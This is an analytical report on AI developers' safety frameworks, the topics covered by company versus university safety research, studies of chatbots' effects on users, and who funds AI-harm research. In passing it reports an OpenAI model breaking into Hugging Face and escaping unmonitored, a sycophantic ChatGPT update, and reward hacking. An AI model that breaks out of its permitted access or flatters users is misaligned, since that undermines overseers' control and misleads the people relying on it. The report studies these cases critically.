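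OpenAI tightened security partly because one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, and it would probably have done so even without a framework. But Astra's threshold added some requirements of its own, including the wider monitoring. By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and it planned to release the model with stronger safeguards (*Path to Astra*). So naming a risk in a framework can delay a product and make it more expensive, but it doesn't necessarily stop the release.

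A company may list a risk and still not watch for it. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. It is also unclear whether OpenAI still has a preparedness team. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

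Listed risks also attract outside evaluators, often with access that the public doesn't have. OpenAI gave METR (2026) a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails and let it read the model's raw reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. In November 2026, OpenAI began placing assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire inside the company to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). People who study a model's social impact mostly publish their results after the model's release, too late to delay it.

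Naming a risk has little effect on what OpenAI does unless the company also sets a threshold for it. OpenAI now names manipulation but has no threshold for it, so no test result can trigger a pause, and nobody has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

### The case for a short list

Developers give several good reasons for keeping their lists short. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks receive attention "commensurate with their magnitude". If a hundred harms could each stop a release, the company might loosen every threshold until none of them could stop one. Irreversibility also matters, because a developer can't recall a pathogen the way it can withdraw a rude chatbot. A framework is also a reasonable place to address rare disasters, because complaints, sales figures and lawsuits provide no warning of them.

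Anthropic says its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address concerns outside its safety framework, and Google DeepMind and Meta likewise refer to their wider practices. Policies outside a framework can still affect how models are tested. For example, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in 2025 without putting it in the Preparedness Framework. After withdrawing the update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, it also said it would let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

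Critics can reply that a developer may quietly relax an internal launch rule, whereas removing a category from a published framework attracts attention, as it did when OpenAI removed persuasion. The other policies also seldom state publicly what level of harm would be unacceptable. And the severity rule is more likely to count a single disaster than harm that accumulates steadily. A harm that kills 2,000 people one at a time is as deadly as a disaster that kills 2,000 at once, even if the disaster could more easily have been far worse.

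A framework could cover more harms without treating each one as seriously as a pandemic. In April 2026 Google DeepMind introduced a lower threshold, the "tracked capability level", for risks that are significant but less than severe, with proportionate safeguards. A developer could use the same approach for discrimination or emotional dependence, requiring a test and a published result without threatening to halt development. So far Google DeepMind has set these levels only for weapons of mass destruction and for the risks from automated AI research and misalignment, though it says it may add others.

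## What companies' published safety research covers

Developers also study harms that no safety framework lists, and their published papers are the main public record of that work. An organisation's research portfolio is the distribution of its research across topics. Unlike safety frameworks, developers' portfolios can be compared with those of universities, which also publish AI research but don't sell chatbots.

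Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They distinguish pre-deployment research, which studies a model before release, from post-deployment research, which studies its effects once people use it. They conclude that companies increasingly focus on pre-deployment research and neglect post-deployment research.

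### From 9,439 papers to 1,178

The sample runs from January 2020 to March 2025. Most of it comes from OpenAlex, an open database of research, where the team searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex has no papers from Anthropic and patchy coverage of OpenAI, so the team also collected research from those two companies' websites, leaving out system cards. This produced 9,439 papers on generative AI.

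To find the papers on safety and reliability, the team first searched for 23 terms such as "bias", "risk" and "testing", which removed about half of the sample. An OpenAI language model then screened out most of the remaining papers based on their titles and abstracts, leaving 1,178. It also sorted each of these into one of eight categories, including alignment (making a model behave as people intend), testing and evaluation, ethics and bias, and post-deployment risks.

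Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. After this adjustment, the sample is equivalent to 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

Google DeepMind, which in this study includes the rest of Google, accounts for 969 of the 1,527 company papers, or 63 per cent. Microsoft accounts for another 24 per cent, while OpenAI and Anthropic together make up only 8 per cent. An average across companies therefore mostly reflects Google and could hide a large change at OpenAI or Anthropic.

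Companies publish fewer papers than the six universities, but their papers are cited an average of 78 times each, compared with 22 for university papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities. Their choice of subjects probably influences what everyone else studies, so a gap in their research may matter more than the number of missing papers would indicate.

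Safety and reliability research makes up about 16 per cent of the companies' output and 12 per cent of the universities', but the companies cover a narrower range of subjects. Their safety work is mainly on alignment and testing, which have both grown quickly, and they publish few papers on policy or post-deployment risks. Universities have far more influence on ethics and bias, and Strauss and colleagues even write that only academic researchers now pay attention to the subject.

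### The counts as rates

Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for keywords linked to eight high-risk areas. Only 4 per cent of company papers (about 67) and 6 per cent of university papers (about 217) matched. They report the results for each area as counts, but the universities published more than twice as many papers, so the table converts the counts into shares of each group's output. Its last column shows the proportion of matching papers that the language model classified as being about safety.

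| Area | Company papers | University papers | Matches classed as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) | 38% |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) | 26% |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) | 18% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) | 28% |
| Behavioural effects | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) | 38% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) | 85% |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) | 94% |
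| Accuracy | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) | 55% |

Companies publish on misinformation and medicine at a much lower rate than universities, on accuracy at a higher rate, and on behavioural effects at about the same rate. Behavioural effects include sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user) and persuasion. At the universities' rate, the companies would have published about 23 papers on misinformation instead of 8, 12 on accuracy instead of 24, and 7 on behavioural effects instead of 6.

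The overall figures of 4 and 6 per cent therefore combine different results. Excluding accuracy, roughly 3 per cent of company papers and 5 per cent of university papers match. Ordinary testing exposes wrong answers but not convincing fakes, which may explain both why companies lead on accuracy and why model cards omit fraud.

Companies wrote about behavioural effects about as often as universities did, but this is not much of a defence because companies have better access to data. A company that runs a chatbot can study how millions of people use it, whereas outside researchers mostly rely on old or heavily aggregated collections of chats.

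The 4 per cent figure is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the same team, misreads it when it states that 96 per cent of companies' "safety" outputs stop at pre-deployment concerns. If all 67 matching papers were about safety, they would make up 26 per cent of the companies' 255 safety papers.

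The true figure is lower, because many of the matches are not safety papers. A paper on summarising hospital records can match the medical search without discussing any harm. Applying the percentages in the table's last column to both groups gives about 32 company and 82 university safety papers in the high-risk areas, or roughly 12 and 19 per cent of each group's safety research. This assumes that the percentages are the same for both groups, which the table doesn't show. The estimate suggests that companies do neglect these areas relative to universities, but far less than "96 per cent" implies.

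### Profit, extinction risk or both

Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to commercial incentives and concern about existential risk. A company may not want to publish evidence that its product misleads or harms people, since regulators, customers and opposing lawyers can read it. They also trace alignment and evaluation research to the view that the danger lies in the model itself, because a sufficiently capable one might act on its own. That view favors studying the model before release and spending less time on its use in advertising, hiring or hospitals.

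The counts can't show which of the two motives is at work, because either would lead to a lot of alignment research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to sell, and it is also an obvious project for someone who worries about losing control of AI. Delaney and colleagues, whose collection of company papers Strauss and colleagues reuse in part, looked at incentives more directly.

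Neither motive fully explains how the wider field has changed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracked safety papers from companies and universities. Work on understanding how models operate fell from 56 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 per cent in 2025, while work on attacking, defending or restricting models rose from 18 to 60 per cent. The study links the shift to the spread of chat models, which gave researchers something to attack and protect. Company researchers may have moved towards testing partly because the rest of the field did, although companies also released the chat models that attracted researchers to this work.

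### How much the searches missed

The keyword search for behavioural effects covers words related to sycophancy, persuasion, addictiveness and "reward hacking", in which a model finds an unintended way to score well in training, often with no direct effect on users. The list has no term for emotional reliance, loneliness, companionship or self-harm, so the search was unlikely to pick up papers on relationships with chatbots. This weakens the finding that none of the behavioural papers covered addiction or such relationships.

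The search would have missed OpenAI's largest study of the subject, because its abstract discusses "emotional well-being" and "dependence" but contains none of the behavioural keywords. The other keyword lists have similar gaps. The misinformation list includes "spam" and "phishing" but not "deepfake", "fraud" or "scam", and the medical list includes "hospital" and "clinician" but not "patient" or "mental health". These omissions affect universities as well as companies, so they make the absolute figures less reliable more than they do the comparison between the two groups. The comparison would be less reliable only if companies and universities tended to use different words for the same harm.

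Searching only titles and abstracts also misses long papers that deal with a harm in one chapter. The team also left out system cards, which has a bigger effect because developers publish many of their tests of persuasion and, more recently, emotional reliance there. System cards are usually less detailed than papers and seldom peer reviewed, so there are good reasons to count them separately. But a company that moved its work on a harm from papers to system cards would appear to have stopped working on it.

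Another weakness of the classification is that the model could give each paper only one category, and it put several well-known papers on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment or elsewhere. The team had also named the alignment category "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", so any growth in alignment research appears as growth in pre-deployment research. When the researchers used two other models to assess the papers on testing and evaluation, the models estimated that 15 to 35 per cent dealt substantively with post-deployment issues, with little difference between companies and universities. Strauss and colleagues report no comparison of the main classifications with human judgements, and they name different OpenAI models in different parts of the paper.

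Unpublished research is the hardest gap to assess. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back research to protect its competitive position, and Strauss and colleagues found that its publications fell particularly steeply between 2023 and 2024. They did not collect papers from Meta's website, so their count of 64 Meta papers is probably too low.

A company can look more devoted to safety than it is if it keeps much of its other research secret. A commenter on the blog post *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* points out that leading developers rarely share research that improves their best models but often publish their safety work. If a company completed 100 projects, five of them on safety, and published all five but only 25 of the other 95, safety would make up 17 per cent of its published research but only 5 per cent of its work. The companies'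 16 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how they divide their staff and money.

### The longer record of responsible-AI research

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) found a similar narrowness before chatbots became widespread. It studied "responsible AI" research, meaning work on the ethical, social and legal side of AI, in peer-reviewed papers from 2010 to 2022. Of 1,771 companies that held at least one American AI patent, 519 had published AI research, and only 34.5 per cent of those 519 had published anything on responsible AI.

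Companies vary widely around the average. IBM, Google and Microsoft published responsible-AI research at rates comparable to those of elite universities. Half of the 50 most-cited papers at three leading responsible-AI conferences had at least one industry author. Most of the gap in quantity therefore comes from companies that build or use AI but publish little or nothing about its effects.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the topics of 10,799 abstracts, leaving out collaborations between companies and universities. They used a clustering program to sort the abstracts into ten groups by vocabulary. The companies' papers concentrated on bias, explainable AI (methods for showing why a system reached a decision), fairness and interaction between people and AI. Universities wrote more about ethical and moral concerns. In a separate search for terms, human rights and environmental concerns appeared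 less often in the companies' papers. Other statistical methods gave similar results.

The comparison rests on only 391 company papers, against 10,408 from universities. The program that identified responsible-AI papers was trained mainly on papers from three conferences on ethics and society, so it may have missed more technically written safety research. The researchers repeated the comparison of output twice, once with a keyword list from eight experts and once with a language model. Both checks confirmed that companies publish proportionally less of this research, although all three methods depend on someone's idea of what counts as responsible AI.

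Ahmed and colleagues think companies may prefer subjects that are easier to commercialise. Explaining a loan decision, for example, can help a bank satisfy its regulator, but a paper on the emissions of large models doesn't give a developer a product to sell. Conferences may also influence which topics company researchers choose. In 2022, 37 per cent of papers at conventional AI conferences had an industry author, compared with 20 to 23 per cent at responsible-AI conferences. According to *Whose Safety?*, almost half of the ethics papers at two of the main machine-learning conferences concern privacy, and those conferences rarely publish work on governance or public participation. A company researcher who wants colleagues to notice a paper therefore has a reason to choose a technical topic.

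Bias was one of the most common subjects of company research in Ahmed and colleagues' data, but Strauss and colleagues report that companies' attention to it has waned. The two samples differ too much to prove a decline, though one would fit with Meta's release reports, which went from detailed results on bias to vague remarks.

A company may publish research on a harm without using the results. Ahmed and colleagues searched more than 32 million citations from patents to research papers and found that companies' patents rarely cite responsible-AI research. Patents are a crude measure of what goes into a product, since a developer can remove a stereotype from a chatbot without patenting anything, but the finding is still a reason not to infer how a company builds its products from the research it publishes.

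### Company studies of users since 2025

Strauss and colleagues' sample ends just as OpenAI began to publish on emotional reliance. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the kind of post-deployment research that Strauss and colleagues had found missing. The researchers used automated classifiers to check more than 3 million conversations for signs of loneliness, dependence and similar problems, without anyone reading the conversations. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months and collected 4,076 survey responses.

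The project also included a randomised trial in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. The heaviest users reported more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Voice conversations were associated with better well-being after adjusting for time spent on them, but longer use was associated with worse well-being. The researchers randomised the version of ChatGPT and the instructions but not the amount of use, so dependence may have caused some of the heavy use. Emotional conversations were concentrated among a small number of people, so an average across all users would have hidden most of the problem.

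*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that the study gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions. The researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

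In April 2025, a ChatGPT update that flattered users exposed a similar gap between research and testing. OpenAI admitted afterwards, in a passage that the AI Disclosures Project quotes, that it had no "specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy". It was researching emotional reliance but had not added the results to its pre-release checks, so publishing more research would not have prevented the mistake.

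OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07 per cent of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these percentages amounted to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can alter the estimates considerably.

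The same publication reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 97 per cent of a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI put new tests for emotional reliance and mental health in an addendum to the model's system card, a type of document that Strauss and colleagues excluded. *Update on mental health-related work* later announced methods that simulate long conversations, in which OpenAI had found its safeguards less reliable.

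OpenAI defined an acceptable answer, chose the test conversations and built the automated grader. Clinicians working with the company also judged the new model better than GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. All of these results are about what ChatGPT wrote. A reply that encourages a lonely user to call a friend passes the test whether or not the user calls anyone. Measuring the effect on users still requires studies that follow people over time, like the 2025 trial.

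One of Anthropic's two large published studies of how Claude affects its users, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), drew on a million conversations from March and April 2026. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the conversations in which people sought personal guidance, according to the passage Willison (2026) quotes. The rate was 25 per cent for conversations about relationships and 38 per cent for those about spirituality. Anthropic used the findings to create training data, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as the model before it. The research changed Anthropic's next product within a few months, which did not happen with OpenAI's break reminder.

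*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined how a chatbot can weaken a person's own judgement, a less obvious harm. Its classifiers are designed to detect, for example, cases where Claude confidently says what is right or wrong and the user accepts this without thinking it through. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that the study covered 1.5 million conversations and found such cases rare. The people affected at first rated the conversations positively. A developer that relied on user ratings to find this harm would therefore miss it, and training a model on those ratings could make it more common.

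### What has narrowed and what has not

Companies now publish much more about sycophancy, emotional reliance and mental health than they did when the sample ended, and this work, along with Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation, has narrowed the gap on behavioural effects. But nobody has repeated the count. The version of the paper published in *IEEE Access*, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), still uses data ending in March 2025. A new count might show little change, because six more company papers on behavioural effects would double the total but leave it below 1 per cent of the companies' output.

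The best evidence on other subjects is Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed more than 150 papers, websites and other documents to assess 13 developers. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect the labour market. By early 2025, for instance, Anthropic had begun an Economic Index, which uses Claude conversations to track the kinds of work people do with AI. Such data can show that many people draft legal documents with a chatbot, but not whether a law firm has hired fewer juniors as a result.

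Developers have studied and warned about the risk that AI may replace entry-level workers. But according to Partnership on AI, they have published no research on how they source labour or on the abuse of workers who help make AI.

Fraud also remains poorly measured. Developers report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, but Partnership on AI found that the prevalence of other kinds of misuse is still unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic publish case studies of scammers whose accounts they have closed, but these can't show whether such scams are becoming more common.

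The new user studies come mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic and cover people who use those companies' own apps. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations without exposing individuals, did not cover business customers who build their own products on Claude. A companion app that runs on another company's model could fall outside both companies' research, even though its users may be the most attached to their chatbots.

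Outsiders can't fill the gap without the underlying records. Strauss and colleagues propose that developers of high-risk applications give vetted researchers limited access to privacy-protected logs, with deeper access for auditors and regulators. They compare this to banks' mandatory reports of suspicious transactions. The law protects banks that file these reports in good faith, and AI companies would need similar protection because a log that helps a researcher understand how a chatbot fosters dependence could also help a family sue.

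## Which AI harms funders pay people to study

Outside researchers need salaries as well as records, so their funders help decide which harms anyone specializes in. Much of their funding comes from a few foundations and wealthy individuals. The political scientist Charli Carpenter has studied a similar concentration of influence among human rights and humanitarian campaigners, who ignore far more causes than they adopt.

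### How campaigners choose their causes

Most studies of campaigns cover ones that got started, which makes it hard to tell why others didn't. *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks* (Carpenter, 2007) uses focus groups to examine how humanitarian practitioners thought about a cause that had received little attention, the stigma against children born of wartime rape.

Carpenter's later book, *"Lost" Causes*, also covers a cause that campaigners did adopt, a ban on autonomous weapons. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, she points out that when campaigners took up "killer robots", the weapons did not exist and the public had barely heard of them. The campaigners did not try to ban depleted uranium munitions, which critics say have harmed the health of thousands of people, or military drones, which already worried the public. So neither the number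 of victims nor public concern can explain their choice.

Carpenter attributes this to a few central organisations that act as gatekeepers. E-International Relations' *Review* of the book contrasts this view with the common picture of campaign groups as free agents with equal power. Organisations such as Human Rights Watch have staff, contacts and a reputation that small groups lack. Others take a cause more seriously when one of these organisations adopts it, and its proponents struggle to find allies if the organisation declines. A few academics had been warning about autonomous weapons since 2009, but the campaign grew quickly only after Human Rights Watch published a report on them in November 2012.

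In *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014) asked practitioners how the central organisations in advocacy networks choose causes. They named the person promoting the cause, the organisation considering it, the political context, the issue itself and relations within the network. When they judged specific causes, they mentioned the last two much more consistently than the rest. An organisation may therefore turn down a worthy cause because the cause belongs to a partner's field. These are the practitioners' own explanations of their decisions, which may leave out less flattering reasons. Other scholars put more weight on individual campaigners, who move between organisations and compete for work.

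Data labour could easily be overlooked, because a trade union may see the labelling of violent text as a technology problem, while a digital rights group may see it as a problem for unions.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the nearest equivalent to a gatekeeper in AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, has rough estimates for 11 funders. They total about $550 million for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving supplied $400 million, or a little over 70 per cent. For 2026 the total rises to roughly $1.8 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share falls to about 56 per cent because other funders are growing even faster, particularly the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy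 donors. Some of these funders give to each other, so the totals count some money twice.

Coefficient Giving published its figures in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The table compares them with the amounts other large private funders have announced.

| Funder | Amount | Stated priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI | $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Technical AI safety, security, and building up the field |
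| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025, over $150 million so far in 2026 | Biological risks |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million in 2025, $20–40 million planned for 2026 | Mostly extinction risk from AI |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, security |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130 million in its first grants | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |

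Coefficient Giving is explicitly concerned with extreme outcomes. Its call for proposals on AI governance, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, lists as the first extreme risk that misaligned AI could permanently disempower humanity or drive it extinct. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute.

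The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that 86 per cent of that year's grants went to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity. It classifies the 89 recipients mainly from their websites, and its "AI" category includes every kind of AI harm. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* sets out broader plans, with $2–4 million, about a tenth of the planned total, for "fairness", which covers monopoly, unfair discrimination and who benefits from AI. A separate climate round also has a budget of $2–4 million but isn't limited to AI. The announcement calls AI's current effect on the environment "tiny on a global scale".

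Humanity AI is a coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, the members will make some grants from a pooled fund and others separately, in line with shared priorities. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of the separate grants a foundation would have made anyway.

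The pooled fund has been much smaller than the headline total. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000 each and $3 million for a project to give communities a say in how AI is used. One of the ten went to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded and which has helped data workers document their own conditions. The remaining $10 million is for an open call that Humanity AI (2026) launched in September for community-led projects on education, labour and the arts. The call does not list democracy or security, the coalition's other two priorities.

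Spread evenly over five years, Humanity AI's money comes to $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The Resolution grant alone is larger than Humanity AI's yearly amount. But the comparison exaggerates the imbalance in research as a whole, because many academics study bias or labour on ordinary university salaries. Coefficient Giving's figure also counts commitments, including some grants that will pay for several years of work.

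The funders' categories are even harder to compare than their totals. Humanity AI's "security" covers driverless cars and automated decisions about credit, so a study of biased lending could count as security research there. Coefficient Giving lists security alongside technical safety, and the OpenAI Foundation has a programme for protecting computer systems. A combined total for "security" would therefore be meaningless. None of these funders publishes a breakdown that shows how much it spends on fraud, bias or data labour.

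### Government money

Governments sometimes announce which harms they will not prioritise. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Its backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

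The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has paid for research on a wider range of harms, often with a partner interested in one of them. The NSF and Amazon shared the cost of a $20 million programme on fairness in AI. The NSF also ran a programme on safe machine learning with Open Philanthropy, and one on responsible technology with several foundations, including Ford. These partnerships let private funders influence what a public agency supports. Political changes can also end NSF funding, as in April 2025, when the agency cancelled grants that it said no longer fitted its priorities, including some on diversity and misinformation.

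### How a funder's choice spreads

A call for proposals can change what people work on before anyone receives a grant. In June 2026, Arizona State University told its researchers that Coefficient Giving expected to spend $10–30 million on AI's effects on health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries (*Funding Opportunity*, 2026). A health researcher who had never thought about "transformative AI" then had a reason to spend a few weeks on it. Even an unsuccessful applicant may take the idea to another funder.

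The *AI safety funder bulletin* says that Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research rather than waiting for applications. It also encourages people, particularly staff at AI companies, to start organisations that it thinks should exist. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. In one case, 12 days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. This speed is useful in a fast-moving field, but it makes grants depend heavily on the judgement of a few employees, and people whose subjects are unfamiliar to those employees may never get a first conversation.

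Grants then pay for training and jobs. Coefficient Giving directs newcomers to courses from BlueDot Impact and to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, both of which it has funded. The 80,000 Hours job board lists vacancies at other organisations that Coefficient Giving funds. A student can therefore learn about a risk, train to study it and find a job studying it through organisations supported by the same foundation.

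The number of jobs depends on the size of the grants. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, one of Humanity AI's $500,000 grants would pay for two or three researchers for a year. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. On the same assumption, that would pay for about 175 researchers for both years, although the laboratory also needs a lot of computing power.

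These researchers are then available when officials, companies or journalists need an expert. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside groups, including Redwood, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Few organisations could have done that work at short notice, and Redwood could partly because funders had already paid for its staff. No comparable team was available to investigate working conditions at a labelling contractor.

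Funders also support programs that work with officials and journalists. Open Philanthropy supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. *Politico* reported in 2023 that critics saw these fellowships as a way to steer Congress's attention towards extreme risks. One of Humanity AI's first grants went to the Pulitzer Center, which trains reporters to cover AI.

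Funders also take cues from each other, much as Carpenter's campaigners do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends organisations to other donors, and the fund promises to match outside donations to some recipients. A new grant-maker, Lightcone Commons, uses the same selection process and has money from both Tallinn and Moskovitz.

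Each of these steps is plausible, but there seems to be no study that follows the whole path from a grant to a quotation in a newspaper. People who already worry about a risk are more likely to apply for money to study it, so the funder may have supported experts who already had these concerns. Groups can also get quoted without large grants. The AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the industry, has been a prominent voice for years on a budget far below $35 million a year. A useful test would measure how often the press quotes researchers before and after they receive a large grant, and compare the change with that for applicants who narrowly missed one.

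### Money from AI companies

The largest new funder with wealth from an AI company is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's programme on AI's risks and describes it in *Resilience in the age of AI*. Three of the programme's four subjects (biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety) are close to the risks in OpenAI's safety framework. The fourth, AI's effect on young people, is the subject of many lawsuits against the company. The foundation has a separate programme on jobs, but its stated priorities do not include bias, data labour or the environment.

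Some of the people who choose these grants used to work at the foundations that already dominated the field. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reports that Jacob Trefethen, who oversaw science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, has joined the OpenAI Foundation. This fits the view that people take their priorities with them when they change organisations.

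The OpenAI Foundation also funds work other than research on AI harms. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 local non-profits, mainly to explore how AI could help their work. The non-profits don't have to use OpenAI's products, but testing how a chatbot could help a theatre, for example, is different from studying how chatbots affect actors' jobs.

Company announcements also mix cash with products. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), the $1 billion consists of AI tools, training and technical help for essential services. Two months later, OpenAI promised $2 million for research on AI and children. The two sums are not comparable, because giving away access to its own tools can cost a company much less than the list price.

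The terms of OpenAI's $2 million pledge are fairly good. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the research teams will control their conclusions, and that negative and inconclusive results will be published. These terms protect the findings, but whoever writes the call for proposals still chooses which questions the research addresses.

The form of a grant can further narrow what researchers study. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's tool for training models. Its suggested topics include making open models safer and understanding how alignment fails. Credits are very useful for experiments on these topics, but they can't pay for interviews with data labellers in Nairobi.

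### The tobacco comparison

In the best-known criticism of company funding for AI research, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) argues that technology companies' funding of universities can serve the same four purposes as the tobacco industry's once did. It can make a company look responsible, influence universities' decisions, influence what individual scientists study, and identify sympathetic academics.

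The tobacco industry began funding research in 1954, soon after the public learned of the link between smoking and lung cancer. By 1986 its research council had awarded more than $130 million in grants and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the work was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often made the funding decisions. They refused proposals that accepted smoking was dangerous and sought out projects on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The companies could then show juries a long list of the universities they had supported. By paying scientists to study other questions, the industry could protect itself without anyone falsifying a result.

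Abdalla and Abdalla found that the technology industry had similarly close ties to research on AI ethics. Large technology companies sponsored FAccT, a conference on the social effects of technology, in each of its first three years. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, at a large technology company. The remaining workshop's organisers included four heads of AI at big banks.

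The NeurIPS figure is less damning than it sounds, because many AI researchers work for these companies. If 40 per cent of potential organisers had such a job and each workshop picked five people at random, a workshop would have about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of including at least one company employee. Companies could therefore be involved in nearly every workshop without trying to control the subject.

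Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge weaknesses in their comparison with tobacco companies. They say they cannot prove that technology companies mean to influence academics, whereas lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release documents that revealed their intentions. They also say they chose tobacco partly to exploit readers' "negative gut reaction". That reaction may make people look harder at a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that the conflict has distorted research. Cigarettes are also a poor match for AI, which has many legitimate uses and which companies must study to build.

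The evidence that sponsorship affects findings is better in medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review, which *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) cites, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were about 27 per cent more likely than other studies to report favourable results. No equally thorough review exists for AI.

Social media research is a closer comparison. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found such ties in 49 per cent of the papers, but only 20 per cent disclosed a tie anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had such a tie.

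Papers with company ties got about twice as much attention as the rest, counting academic citations, news stories and policy documents. That could be because companies promote them or because company data improves them. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the support. Academics who edit social media papers for these journals were more likely to have ties than ordinary authors, so companies' priorities could affect independent work as well.

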